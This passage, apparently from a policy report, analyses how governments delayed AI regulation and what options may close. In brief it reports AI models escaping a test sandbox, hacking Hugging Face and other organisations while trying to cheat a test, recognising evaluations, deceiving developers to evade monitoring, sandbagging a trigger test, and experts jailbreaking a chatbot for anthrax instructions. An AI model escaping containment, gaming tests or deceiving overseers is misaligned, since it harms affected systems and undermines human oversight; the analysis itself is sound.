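Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* notes that replacing one model with another on a classified network takes minutes, while retraining the people who rely on it takes much longer. Each model responds a little differently to the same instructions, so a team that has spent months adjusting its prompts has to test them again. If one step feeds into the next, an early error can spoil all the later steps. An organisation that uses AI agents for whole tasks therefore has more to rebuild than one whose staff only ask a chatbot questions.

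The Pentagon staff could return to Excel because they still knew how to use it, but they may not keep that skill. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń and colleagues studied experienced doctors in Poland. Before their clinics introduced AI, the doctors found at least one growth that could become cancerous in 28.4% of patients. A few months after, they found one in 22.4% of the patients they examined without AI. The study was not a randomised trial, so other changes at the clinics may explain some of the fall, and the AI was a specialised system rather than a frontier model. But if the effect is real, a clinic that switched off its AI would for a time find these growths in fewer patients than if it had never installed it.

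Italy provides a rare measurement of the effects of suddenly losing access to an AI system. On 31 March 2023 its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there for about four weeks. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared the output of more than 8,000 software developers in Italy and other European countries. Output in Italy fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Many people had found ways around the block, so the recovery does not show that the developers could manage without ChatGPT.

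*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), a later study by the same economists, covered over 36,000 developers. It found that the ban made experienced developers less productive at routine tasks, but that less experienced developers briefly produced more and better work. The first estimate should therefore not be taken as a measure of the harm from losing AI. ChatGPT was also only four months old when Italy blocked it, and developers had not yet handed whole tasks to agents. Repeating the study in 2026 would probably give a very different result.

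### Dependence on a few suppliers

An organisation can have several suppliers and still depend on one of them. Before the dispute, the Pentagon used models from OpenAI, Google and xAI in unclassified settings, according to Axios, but only Claude had been cleared for its classified networks. Michael later told reporters that relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute, since any developer can fall behind its rivals. An organisation that depends on one model faces a delay while alternatives are certified, which it can avoid by clearing a second model before it needs one.

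Private firms seem to spread their risk more. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, surveyed 100 technology executives for *How 100 Enterprise CIOs Are Building and Buying Gen AI in 2025* and found that 37% used five or more models. But some said switching was becoming harder as they built more elaborate processes around each model.

Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, found that only 11% of the companies it surveyed had changed supplier in the previous year, while 66% had moved to a newer model from the same supplier. Its *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update* also estimated that OpenAI's share of business use had fallen from 50% to 25% in about eighteen months. Both findings can be true if companies use a different supplier for new projects without moving their old ones. A change in market share is therefore weak evidence that existing systems are easy to move.

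Falling prices make it cheaper to keep a second AI supplier. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* found that the price of using a model about as good as GPT-3.5 fell from $20 per million tokens (fragments of text) in November 2022 to seven cents in October 2024. But low prices also encourage organisations to use AI for more of their work. A company that switches models to save money may therefore become more dependent on AI, even as it relies less on any one developer.

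### Attachment to GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed the older GPT-4o from ChatGPT's model choices. Many users were furious. Some had built their working habits around GPT-4o, and others thought of it as a friend. Within about a day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said paying subscribers could have it back.

Huiqian Lai studied 1,482 social media posts about the episode in *"Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human"* (2026) and found practical dependence, emotional attachment, and resentment at having no choice. People who post about losing a model are the ones most upset by it, so the study explains the anger but doesn't show how common it was.

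OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users, so that could still be several hundred thousand people. The figure also excludes people who missed the model but had no paid subscription, since by then only subscribers could select it. Users protested again, but this time OpenAI went ahead with the removal.

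A better or cheaper rival does little for people who miss a particular model. But users' attachment to GPT-4o did not make it technically hard to withdraw, and OpenAI withdrew it after giving them six months with the alternatives and two weeks' notice. For a government, the difficulty would be political. An official who refused to approve a popular companion model's successor could expect thousands of angry letters, but ordering the existing model off the market would be politically harder.

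### Investment in chips and data centres

Investors can resist a rule even when users would lose little from it. Anthropic told the California court that the Pentagon's measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than 100 business customers had contacted it with doubts about working with the company, and some investors had similar concerns. A developer whose share price depends on future models has a reason to fight any rule that might delay them. Its growing wealth may help it win, which would be consistent with Callander's account of industry power.

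The amount of AI computing power at stake is growing quickly. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If sales grow steadily at that rate, the past year accounts for 60% (1 − 1/2.5) of all the computing power ever sold. A government that waited another year would face owners with about 2.5 times as much computing power, before subtracting any chips they had retired.

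If a regulator refused to approve a new model, however, its developer could still use the chips to run an older model, improve the rejected one or rent capacity to someone else. The approval rule would therefore waste much less of this investment than a ban on training would. Chips also lose value quickly as better ones appear, so part of the loss would happen even without a rule.

Data centres last longer, but many have not been built yet. In November 2026 the International Energy Agency projected that data centres would use about 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, roughly double the 485 they used in 2025, and that AI would account for about three quarters of the increase. Asianet Newsable's report on the projection, *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*, also notes that plans in places such as Texas and Northern Virginia far exceed what local grids can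 supply, and that some projects will never go ahead. A rule announced before construction starts would waste less money than one announced later, because planned spending is not yet a sunk cost.

### Hosted, installed and published models

How hard a deployment is to reverse depends largely on who holds the model and how much work people have built around it.

| Deployment | Who can end it | Main difficulty |
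|---|---|---|
| Chatbot on the developer's servers | The developer, almost at once | Complaints, and users who were attached to the model |
| Hosted model inside an organisation's software | The developer or the organisation | Rebuilding and testing the software |
| Copy installed on a customer's own system | The customer | The same, and the developer cannot switch it off remotely |
| Published weights | Each person who has a copy | Nobody can find or recall every copy |

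A hospital that runs its own copy of a model with published weights does not have to worry that the developer will withdraw it or raise the price. Encouraging public services to use such models would therefore reduce their dependence on a few suppliers, but it would also make a bad release harder to correct, because the developer cannot withdraw copies already in use.

Among hosted and installed systems, the hardest to withdraw are probably those in which agents carry out long chains of work, another supplier would need months of certification, and staff no longer practise the task themselves. The Pentagon faced the first two problems and still completed its withdrawal in seven months. No published case involves all three, and the number of such systems is unknown. Adoption surveys do not cover how long a firm could work without AI, whether it has tested a second supplier, or who could still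 do the work manually.

Agencies and hospitals could find out what depends on a model by switching it off for a day, under supervision, and recording what stopped. The exercise would be disruptive, and unsafe for some services unless staff ran it on a copy of the system. A law that has applied since January 2025 already requires banks in the European Union to plan how they would leave a supplier of critical technology and to test those plans.

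## What governments have done with the time

Waiting can be worthwhile if a government uses the time to learn what a good rule would contain, or to hire the people and develop the tests it would need. The European Union, the United States and Britain have all postponed binding decisions on AI since 2023, and by December 2026 each had had enough time to show results.

### What the European Union postponed

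The EU's AI Act became law in August 2024. It sets duties for companies that develop general-purpose models, including frontier models. It also regulates "high-risk" systems, such as AI that sorts job applications, marks exams, assesses loans, or serves as a safety component in products like lifts and medical devices.

Most of the high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. On 8 July, 25 days earlier, the European Parliament and Council amended the Act through the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), officially Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. The table shows the main changes.

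| Duty or power | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring and lending | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products | August 2027 | August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-made content, for systems already on the market | August 2026 | December 2026 |
| Telling people that they are talking to an AI, and labelling deepfakes | August 2026 | Unchanged |
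| Enforcement against developers of general-purpose models | August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent, or of children | None | December 2026 |

The postponement changed little for frontier developers. Their duties had applied since August 2025, and the European Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce them in August 2026, as planned. According to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), all developers of general-purpose AI must document their models and publish a summary of the training material. Developers of the most advanced models must also address risks such as cyberattacks and loss of human control.

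The EU postponed its rules on sensitive uses of AI but kept to its timetable for rules on the models themselves. Developers do not need approval to release a frontier model, but the AI Office can order changes or a withdrawal afterwards.

### Late standards and late authorities

EU legislators said the delay was needed mainly because the technical standards and the national authorities that would enforce the high-risk duties were behind schedule. The Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate and robust, for example, but companies need a standard to know which tests would prove it. The Commission had asked Europe's standards bodies for the standards in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025. Legislators concluded that keeping the August 2026 date would raise companies' costs by more than it was worth.

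This is a reasonable defence, since a company can hardly comply with a requirement that nobody has spelled out. But governments were responsible for part of the unfinished work. EU countries had until August 2025 to name a contact point for supervising the AI market. By March 2026 only eight of the 27 had told the Commission they had done so, according to a parliamentary briefing cited in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026).

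The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo thinks the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding and that the EU should have used the amendment to fix this. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and concludes that the EU only gave itself more time. The campaign group Finance Watch also objected, telling Euronews (2025) that under the proposals someone could be refused a loan because of a biased model, and that the delay would harm consumers. The later date satisfies neither Raposo, who wants lighter rules, nor Finance Watch, which wants the existing ones sooner.

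Raposo is largely right about the high-risk duties, since companies will face much the same requirements 16 months later. But her verdict is a little harsh, because the same amendment added the ban on sexual images and gave the AI Office new powers over AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, including the power to inspect premises.

The Commission first proposed a more flexible delay. CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI* explains that the duties for high-risk uses would have applied six months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other guidance were ready, and no later than December 2027. Legislators dropped this trigger and kept only the final date. Companies can now plan for a fixed date, and nobody can postpone the duties by being slow to write a standard. However, the duties will not apply sooner if the standards are ready early. If the standards are late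 again, legislators will face the same choice in 2027 as in 2026.

### What the delay leaves behind

The postponement will leave some systems exempt from the high-risk duties well beyond 2027. The duties do not cover a system that reached the market before they applied, unless its developer later makes significant changes to the design. A company that sells one unit before the duties apply can therefore keep selling identical ones afterward.

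A company that starts selling loan-assessment software to private banks in November 2027 can keep selling the same software for years without meeting the high-risk duties. Under the old timetable, the software would have had to be on sale before August 2026 to be exempt. The delay has therefore added 16 months' worth of new products to an exemption with no end date, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

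Many of these products will lose the exemption because software changes often. But a company with an exempt product has a reason not to improve it. The rule makes the old product cheaper to keep than to replace, so the law entrenches older products in a small way.

The late change also penalised companies that had prepared on time, because they had already paid for work that slower rivals could put off. Pindyck observed that firms delay spending when they expect a policy's repeal. Companies have now seen that the EU may move a deadline less than a month before it arrives, so some will probably prepare later next time.

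### State laws in the United States

In 2025 Congress debated whether states should be allowed to regulate AI. The House passed a budget bill that would have stopped them from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, but on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from its version. Congress had still not adopted any federal rule for frontier AI, but the vote left states free to pass and enforce their own.

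Several did. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that state bills on frontier AI had moved away from making developers liable for harm and towards making them publish information. This was partly a response to the controversy over SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. Three state laws show how differently the states have used their time:

- **California:** SB 53 has applied since January 2026. Large frontier developers must publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and developers must report serious safety incidents to the state.
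- **New York:** the governor signed the RAISE Act, which has similar aims, in December 2025. It takes effect in January 2027.
- **Colorado:** a 2024 law on AI in decisions such as hiring and lending was due to apply from February 2026. In August 2025 legislators met to rewrite it, could not agree, and moved the date to the end of June 2026 instead.

Colorado's legislators postponed the effective date of the state's AI law because they had failed to agree on its content. The delay gave them more time to debate, but no particular reason to expect that they would agree.

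Neither California's law nor New York's requires approval before a model is released. Both count deaths or damage as a catastrophe only if they come from a "single incident", as FPF notes, so the harm from hundreds of small attacks aided by a model might not qualify. The federal draft of June 2026, the Great American AI Act, dropped that condition. But it also left out a useful provision in the state laws, which treat it as a reportable incident if a model deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring.

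The draft's sponsors also wanted to override state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The law firm DLA Piper (2026) counted three state laws on frontier developers that the draft could have displaced. Bullock (2026) argues in *Congress Should Do Something* that the draft was the best federal framework for frontier AI yet proposed but would still do more harm than good unless Congress narrowed the override. That seems right, because a state law that already applies is worth more than a federal one whose enforcers have not been hired, even if the federal text is better.

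### The White House accord

Federal policy changed quickly in 2026. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, the federal government had opposed state efforts to regulate frontier AI because it worried about overregulation. In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented ability to attack computer systems. Bullock dates the administration's change of attitude to that announcement. Voluntary reviews of new models followed in June.

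On 29 September, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes it more critically: "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

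On 3 December the companies and the administration agreed on deadlines. The companies are to hire external auditors by 31 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), and the deadlines for control standards and board reviews fall in January. The auditors will therefore start work before anyone has settled the standards they are to apply. A gap of a few weeks hardly matters, since auditors need time to learn how a company works, but vague standards would be a serious problem.

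The accord's one real advantage over legislation is speed. If the companies keep to the dates, auditors will be in place about three months after the signing. The EU took two years to get from its AI Act to enforceable duties for frontier developers, and most of the SAFE AI Act would not apply until 18 months after Congress passed it.

But a report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) calls the accord "nonbinding", so no court can fine a company that misses a deadline. The companies also choose and pay their auditors, who may be reluctant to upset a client. Financial auditors have the same conflict of interest, but they answer to a regulator and investors can sue them.

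The government may still be able to pressure companies without a statute, as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic showed. Such pressure depends on what the sitting president wants, and a later president could let the accord lapse without repealing anything.

### Three bills in Congress

By early December 2026, Congress had three serious proposals for regulating frontier AI. According to Hashim and colleagues, all three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

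| Proposal | Who would test models | Main rule |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | No release of an advanced model without approval |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models must meet government standards, and the government could limit how fast capabilities grow |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |

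The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm others. As an exception to the Act's 18-month wait, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately. That would help in an obvious crisis, but if the danger were less clear, the secretary would have to decide before the new evaluators had started work.

None of the three would override stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable shift. Six months earlier, the main federal proposal would have overridden them for three years. The July version of the FRONTIER Act fell between these positions. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, it would have overridden only new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models.

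Dropping the override may have lost the FRONTIER Act some support. Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the July version, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). Obernolte, the leading Republican, has not formally joined the revised bill, though he and Trahan are still talking. Of the three bills, only the SAFE AI Act has backing from both parties, and it has one Republican backer.

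All of these proposals also came very late in the congressional calendar. Bills that have not passed expire when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so their sponsors will have to introduce them again. Congress has used the time to produce much better texts than it had in 2025, but it has not yet enacted them.

### Britain's policy of learning first

Britain made the clearest official case for learning before legislating. When it launched what is now the AI Security Institute in November 2023, the UK government argued that governments needed to understand AI better before they could regulate it effectively. In July 2024 a newly elected government said it would seek to place requirements on developers of the most powerful models, but by December 2026 Britain still had no AI statute. Regulators apply existing laws on matters such as privacy and product safety, but no law requires developers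 to let the institute test their frontier models or to act on the results.

Government efforts to learn about frontier AI have gone well. The AI Security Institute is part of a government ministry, tests leading models before public release and has put more than £15 million into outside research. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four of the institute's experts tricking a chatbot into giving instructions for making anthrax, and reports that other countries are treating the institute as a model.

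Developers are least likely to cooperate when the institute has found something that would delay a profitable release, which is when it most needs access. There is still a respectable argument for leaving things as they are. Developers already cooperate, and a legal duty might make them more guarded. Britain is also a fairly small market, so a company that disliked a British approval rule could release its model elsewhere first.

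The larger weakness is that Britain never said how much understanding would be enough. The Clinton administration made the same mistake with online privacy in 1997. A government can always understand a changing technology better, so a policy of learning first has no end unless somebody sets one.

### Comparing the three public bodies

The US counterpart of the British institute is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. The two bodies and the EU's AI Office have very different strengths.

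| | UK AI Security Institute | CAISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | About £66 million a year | About $15 million in 2026 | Part of the Commission's budget |
| Access to models | By agreement with developers | By agreement with developers | Can demand access, including to source code |
| Power over a dangerous model | Can advise | Can advise | Can order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it |
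| Fines | None | None | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The British institute's £66 million budget is about $88 million at $1.33 to the pound, or nearly six times CAISI's $15 million. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that only $10 million of CAISI's money comes from Congress's regular appropriations, with the rest from a loan spread over two years. The British budget is almost nine times that $10 million. Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law and AI, has put the British institute's funding at ten times CAISI's, which is somewhat too high on either comparison.

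CAISI's budget is also small for the work it has to do. IFP, an American think tank, estimated that CAISI would need at least $84 million a year to do all the work on AI readiness that the administration's AI Action Plan assigns to it. That is close to what Britain already spends. IFP has an interest in a larger CAISI, but even if CAISI needed only half of IFP's estimate, it would have little more than a third of the money it needs.

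The EU AI Office has strong legal powers, as Christoph explains in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (2026). It can demand documents, then evaluate a model itself, and finally order the developer to fix the model or take it off the market. The maximum fine for a company the size of Alphabet, Google's parent, would exceed €9 billion.

Few people are available to use these powers. The Commission told the European Parliament that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Press reports in July 2026 put the unit's staff at 36 and 38. Recruitment has been slow, and early in 2026 the office still had no head for the safety unit and no lead scientific adviser, as Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported. Christoph cites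 a recommendation that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

The EU legislators who postponed the high-risk duties also gave the office sole responsibility for many AI systems that companies build on their own models. They wrote that the Commission should provide enough money and permanent staff, but left the amount to later budgets.

### How many models could an agency review?

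How well an approval rule worked would depend on the number of staff. The Institute for Security and Technology says a proposed American requirement for assessment before release would bind only in proportion to CAISI's capacity. It also counts only about five frontier developers, few enough for the government to consider doing the assessments itself.

The number of models a unit can review depends heavily on how much work each review takes. As a rough calculation, suppose a unit of 36 people has 30 who can test models, each working 46 weeks a year, for a total of 1,380 person-weeks. If a proper review takes ten people six weeks, the unit can do 23 a year. Five developers that each release five models a year would need 25, so the unit could almost keep up if it did nothing else.

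If each review took twice as long, the same unit could review only 11 or 12 models, fewer than half of the releases. Officials would then have to delay the other models, approve them after a superficial check or let developers choose their own testers. These numbers are invented, and an agency might save time by reviewing minor updates less thoroughly. But an agency that hires steadily can still fall behind if models become harder to test.

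### What governments learned by waiting

The *International AI Safety Report* described an "evidence dilemma", in which governments must either act on thin evidence or risk waiting too long. There is much more evidence in 2026 than there was in 2023, when work on the report began.

Some of the new evidence came from tests by the UK institute, which reported in December 2025 that the best models could complete about half of its beginner-level cybersecurity tasks, up from roughly one in ten in early 2024. The institute had also found a way around the safeguards of every system it had tested, though the safeguards were improving. Its experts needed about 40 times as long to get past one model's protections against biological misuse as they had needed for a model released six months earlier.

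More evidence came from accidents. In July 2026 two OpenAI models escaped from a secure test environment. They used a previously unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet, then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the models were trying to cheat on their test. Days later Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked into three other organisations during testing, according to *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks* (McNeil, 2026).

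These accidents are the best argument that governments learned something by waiting. A simple approval rule would not have prevented them, because it applies when a developer wants to release a model, and these models were still in the developers' own tests. A rule adopted in 2024 would therefore not have covered this danger. The SAFE AI Act, drafted after the accidents, would have evaluators test models before a company uses them internally as well as before it releases them.

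But most of this learning could have happened with a rule in place. OpenAI and Anthropic would still have built and tested their models under an approval rule, and the same accidents could have happened. A legislature could then have extended the rule. The EU took less than eight months to amend its AI Act, from the Commission's proposal in November 2025 to the signing in July 2026, and it added a new ban in the process. Deferral deserves credit only for lessons that a rule would have prevented, such as how the public uses a model that a regulator would have refused to approve.

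Governments also relied on companies to tell them about incidents. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI incident from a company blog post. The AI Office's enforcement powers took effect less than two weeks after the incident became public. With an incident-reporting law backed by penalties, governments might have learned of it sooner, and they could have passed such a law without first deciding whether frontier AI was dangerous.

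### Whether knowledge kept pace

In 2023, governments most needed to know whether frontier models could cause serious harm. The evidence now clearly more than answers that question. Officials no longer have to imagine a model breaking into another company's systems, and the Mythos announcement persuaded even an administration that had been hostile to AI regulation that the danger is real.

An agency that runs an approval rule needs a more practical kind of knowledge, because it has to test a particular model for a few weeks and decide whether it is safe enough to release. That task has probably become harder faster than agencies have learned to do it. The 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* found that models had become more likely to recognise when someone was testing them, which makes good behaviour in a test less reassuring. In December 2026 the UK institute reported that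 newer models are becoming harder to monitor.

This judgement is uncertain because nobody measures either side of it. Improved safeguards against biological misuse are evidence against it, and a better testing method could change it within a year. For now, though, a government that postpones the approval rule until tests are reliable is waiting for something that has recently become more distant.

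Governments could have done much of what they left undone without new knowledge. Nineteen EU countries could have named a contact point without understanding frontier AI better, and Congress could have raised CAISI's budget without waiting for another evaluation. The EU gave its AI Office strong powers but too few testers, while Britain did the reverse, and both could have seen the gap at the time.

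## Expert judgements on which choices are closing and how to keep them open

Nobody can count the decisions that a government will be unable to carry out in five years, so officials have to rely on the judgement of specialists, most of whom also have a policy to promote. The specialists' conclusions are hard to verify, but their reasoning is easier to check because they describe how a particular choice would disappear.

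### Barnett's four groups of pathways

Peter Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt to frontier development. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) asks whether governments could still restrain AI if they later decided they had to. He considers a demanding form of restraint, in which states would ban training runs above a set amount of computing power, move all large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, restrict research that would weaken the limit, and inspect one another. People could keep using existing models.

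He lists 15 ways in which this plan could become harder or impossible, sorts them into four groups, and grades each by how easily governments could reverse it.

| Group | Reversible | Difficult to reverse | Almost impossible to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Cheats defeat the monitoring | Too many untracked chips; untracked chip production | |
| Limits on training | | Training spread over many small sites; failed limits on research | More efficient algorithms; entirely new methods |
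| Dangerous models | | | A developer trains one; someone releases it; a model spreads by itself |
| Politics | Company influence; states that refuse inspection; weak enforcement | Dependence on AI; geopolitical change | |

The grades are Barnett's own judgement, and he gives no method for assigning them. Most are plausible. A country that refuses inspectors can later admit them, but nobody can withdraw a more efficient way to train a model once it is widely known. Calling company influence reversible seems optimistic, though, because in Callander's account an industry that has grown strong enough can block laws that would weaken it.

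The whole "dangerous models" row falls under "almost impossible" because training a model is much easier to monitor than running one. A frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, but a handful can run it. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive, and normal training leaves copies on many chips. A developer could delete every copy and still be unable to prove it to a foreign government. Missiles with several warheads posed the same difficulty once flight testing was over.

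This is a problem for the approval rule, which takes effect only at release. If Barnett is right, a dangerous model will still exist after a government refuses to approve it, and the government will have to guard it indefinitely. Requiring approval before training would avoid this, but officials would then have no model to test, and nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before it exists. A government that wants both kinds of protection would need a rough check before training and a thorough one before release.

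### How long a limit on computing power might last

Developers keep finding ways to reach the same level of ability with less computing power. Barnett cites estimates of this improvement that range from 3 times to 60 times a year. Suppose that a model needs 100,000 chips today and that the number falls in proportion:

| Years from now | Chips needed at 3 times a year | Chips needed at 60 times a year |
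|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 | 33,000 | 1,700 |
| 2 | 11,000 | 28 |
| 4 | 1,200 | Less than one |

A law that regulates models above a fixed amount of training would soon miss models as capable as the ones it was written for. The legislature could keep lowering the limit, but eventually the limit would cover groups of chips too small for anyone to find. If inspectors could find every group of 1,000 or more chips but none smaller, the limit would work for about four years at the low rate and just over one year at the high rate. Finding groups of 100 chips would add only about two years at the low rate and seven months at the high rate.

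These rough figures assume a steady rate of improvement and training runs of constant length. Methods that work in a huge data centre may not work on 28 chips, which have much less memory between them. But each new generation of chips does more work, so the number needed could fall faster than the table shows. After two years, the two estimates differ by a factor of 400. A government could reasonably plan for either, but it would be reckless to count on the slower one.

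*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes a trigger for regulation that would stay useful for longer. A law would cover any company that spends more than a certain amount a year on AI research, regardless of what models it builds. The paper cites OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model that outperformed many larger ones at coding but almost certainly fell below the usual training compute thresholds. A spending test would have covered its developer. Because the test would not cover a small group with a few hundred smuggled chips, it suits the approval rule better than Barnett's plan.

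### Points of no return that nobody can see

Barnett admits that nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or how to tell that a model is capable enough to set off dangerous progress by itself. He concludes that there are "no reliable indicators before a point of no return" and that governments should therefore act early.

One expert's advice to act early is sensible, but it doesn't specify how early. The same advice would have applied in 2023 and could still apply in 2030. It is more useful when the early steps are cheap, as most of those he recommends fairly are. Governments would find out where AI chips are and require new chips to report their location. They would keep chip-making equipment out of countries unlikely to accept inspection, and encourage small customers to rent computing power rather than buy chips. Developers would have to report their models' abilities and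 any accidents. The United States and China would start exchanging information.

None of these steps would slow algorithmic progress, which Barnett rates as almost impossible to reverse. Only restrictions on research could slow it, and he does not ask for those now. Tracking chips would therefore keep his option open for a while, perhaps not long, and governments would still have to decide whether to use it.

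### Radical optionality

Winter and Bullock, whose case for being ready at almost any price came up alongside the economic models, want to keep a different option open. They care less about whether the world could halt training than about whether a government could regulate competently at short notice. Their argument rests on four assumptions:

1. AI may bring about a change as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution within ten years.
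2. Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, or how best to govern them.
3. A technology with such military importance will need some government oversight.
4. Building the capacity for that oversight takes years.

Because of the second assumption, they oppose strict licensing for now, so they would leave the approval rule switched off. Because of the fourth, they recommend many preparations, which they say would have a negligible effect on innovation.

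Reporting is Winter and Bullock's best example. The Biden administration proposed that developers of the most advanced models regularly tell the Commerce Department about their safety tests and security. Winter and Bullock estimate that about five companies would each have had to send an email every few months. The next administration abandoned the idea. The two writers acknowledge that audits would be more of a burden, but some developers have asked for them.

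They also want to protect employees who report a serious danger even when no law has been broken. California's SB 53 protects only certain staff whose work involves catastrophic risks, and the state's general law covers reports of illegal conduct. Releasing a model with Claude Mythos's hacking abilities without warning would probably have been legal, so an employee who reported such a plan might have had little protection.

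They argue for letting an agency update definitions by pointing to SB 1047, a vetoed California bill that would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months after the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. That figure leaves out earlier experiments, but the bill would probably still have missed the model, and changing the threshold would have taken another bill. An agency could have changed it much faster.

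This last measure has a greater drawback than the others. Legislators probably put the $100 million figure in the bill to reassure small companies that it would never apply to them, and letting an agency change the definition would remove that reassurance. The claim that the drawbacks are negligible is convincing for reporting, expert staff and whistleblower protection, but somewhat less so for flexible rules.

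Under Winter and Bullock's proposals, a government would have plenty of well-informed officials but few means of stopping anyone abroad. Under Barnett's, it would know where the chips were but might lack people able to judge a model. Winter and Bullock consider a treaty against frontier development unwise and politically hopeless. Still, the two sets of proposals overlap on reporting, testing and whistleblowers, and a government could adopt those measures without settling whether to halt development.

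### Leicht's case for waiting

Leicht's *A Moving Target* argues for delay more carefully than the usual complaint that regulation kills innovation. He wrote it in July 2025, just after the Senate rejected the moratorium on state AI laws, a result he welcomed. He objects to comprehensive regulation because the right rules depend on technical details that keep changing.

The EU's AI Act is his main example. Its drafters first wrote rules for particular uses of AI, then added rules based on training when general-purpose models arrived. Soon afterwards, developers began to get better results by letting models reason for longer when answering a question, which the drafters had not anticipated.

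Leicht finds no signal that legislators could use to judge when the technology has settled down. Chip purchases are of little help because the same chips can serve many purposes. Research papers sometimes appear only after a company has built the product. Effects on jobs and growth are easier to measure, but a sudden jump in ability could do damage before the statistics came out.

His own forecast gives some support for his caution. In mid-2025 he expected AI agents that could work on long tasks and were trained largely by reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for doing them well. Companies did build such agents. He also thought these systems might depend less on pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text, but progress in pretraining sped up sharply in 2026. A law based on his forecast would have been half right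 after 17 months.

The argument is strong against writing technical tests into a statute, but weaker against a statute that requires developers to get approval and leaves the tests to an agency. The difficulty of finding a signal also counts against waiting, since a government that cannot tell when the technology has settled has no reason to expect a better moment. In the meantime, Leicht supports transparency and a more capable state, as do Barnett and Winter and Bullock. Their agreement on these first steps deserves more weight than any one of their forecasts, because people whose end goals differ this much might be expected to disagree about the first steps too.

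### If-then commitments

A legislature that cannot decide when to act could now pass an if-then commitment, a rule that applies only once a stated condition is met. For instance, the approval rule could take effect only once a developer's model passed a certain test of hacking ability.

Winter and Bullock like the idea of passing rules that take effect only when a set condition is met, but Leicht thinks it works better in theory than in practice. If the condition is vague, such as the opinion of an expert panel, companies cannot tell when the rule will start. If it is precise, they can game it, perhaps by training a model to do badly on the test that triggers the rule. Politicians also get little credit for a law that does nothing at first and may never take effect.

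The political difficulty seems easier to solve. A bill could impose reporting duties immediately, which would give its sponsors something to announce, and make only the approval requirement conditional. Measurement is harder, especially now that models are better at recognising tests. Several conditions would be safer than one, and some need no separate test, such as how much a developer spends in a year or whether a model broke into a system while being evaluated.

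Legislators may still be reluctant to make the start of a duty depend on a condition. The EU dropped the Commission's proposed trigger for its high-risk duties and set a fixed date instead.

### Sunset clauses

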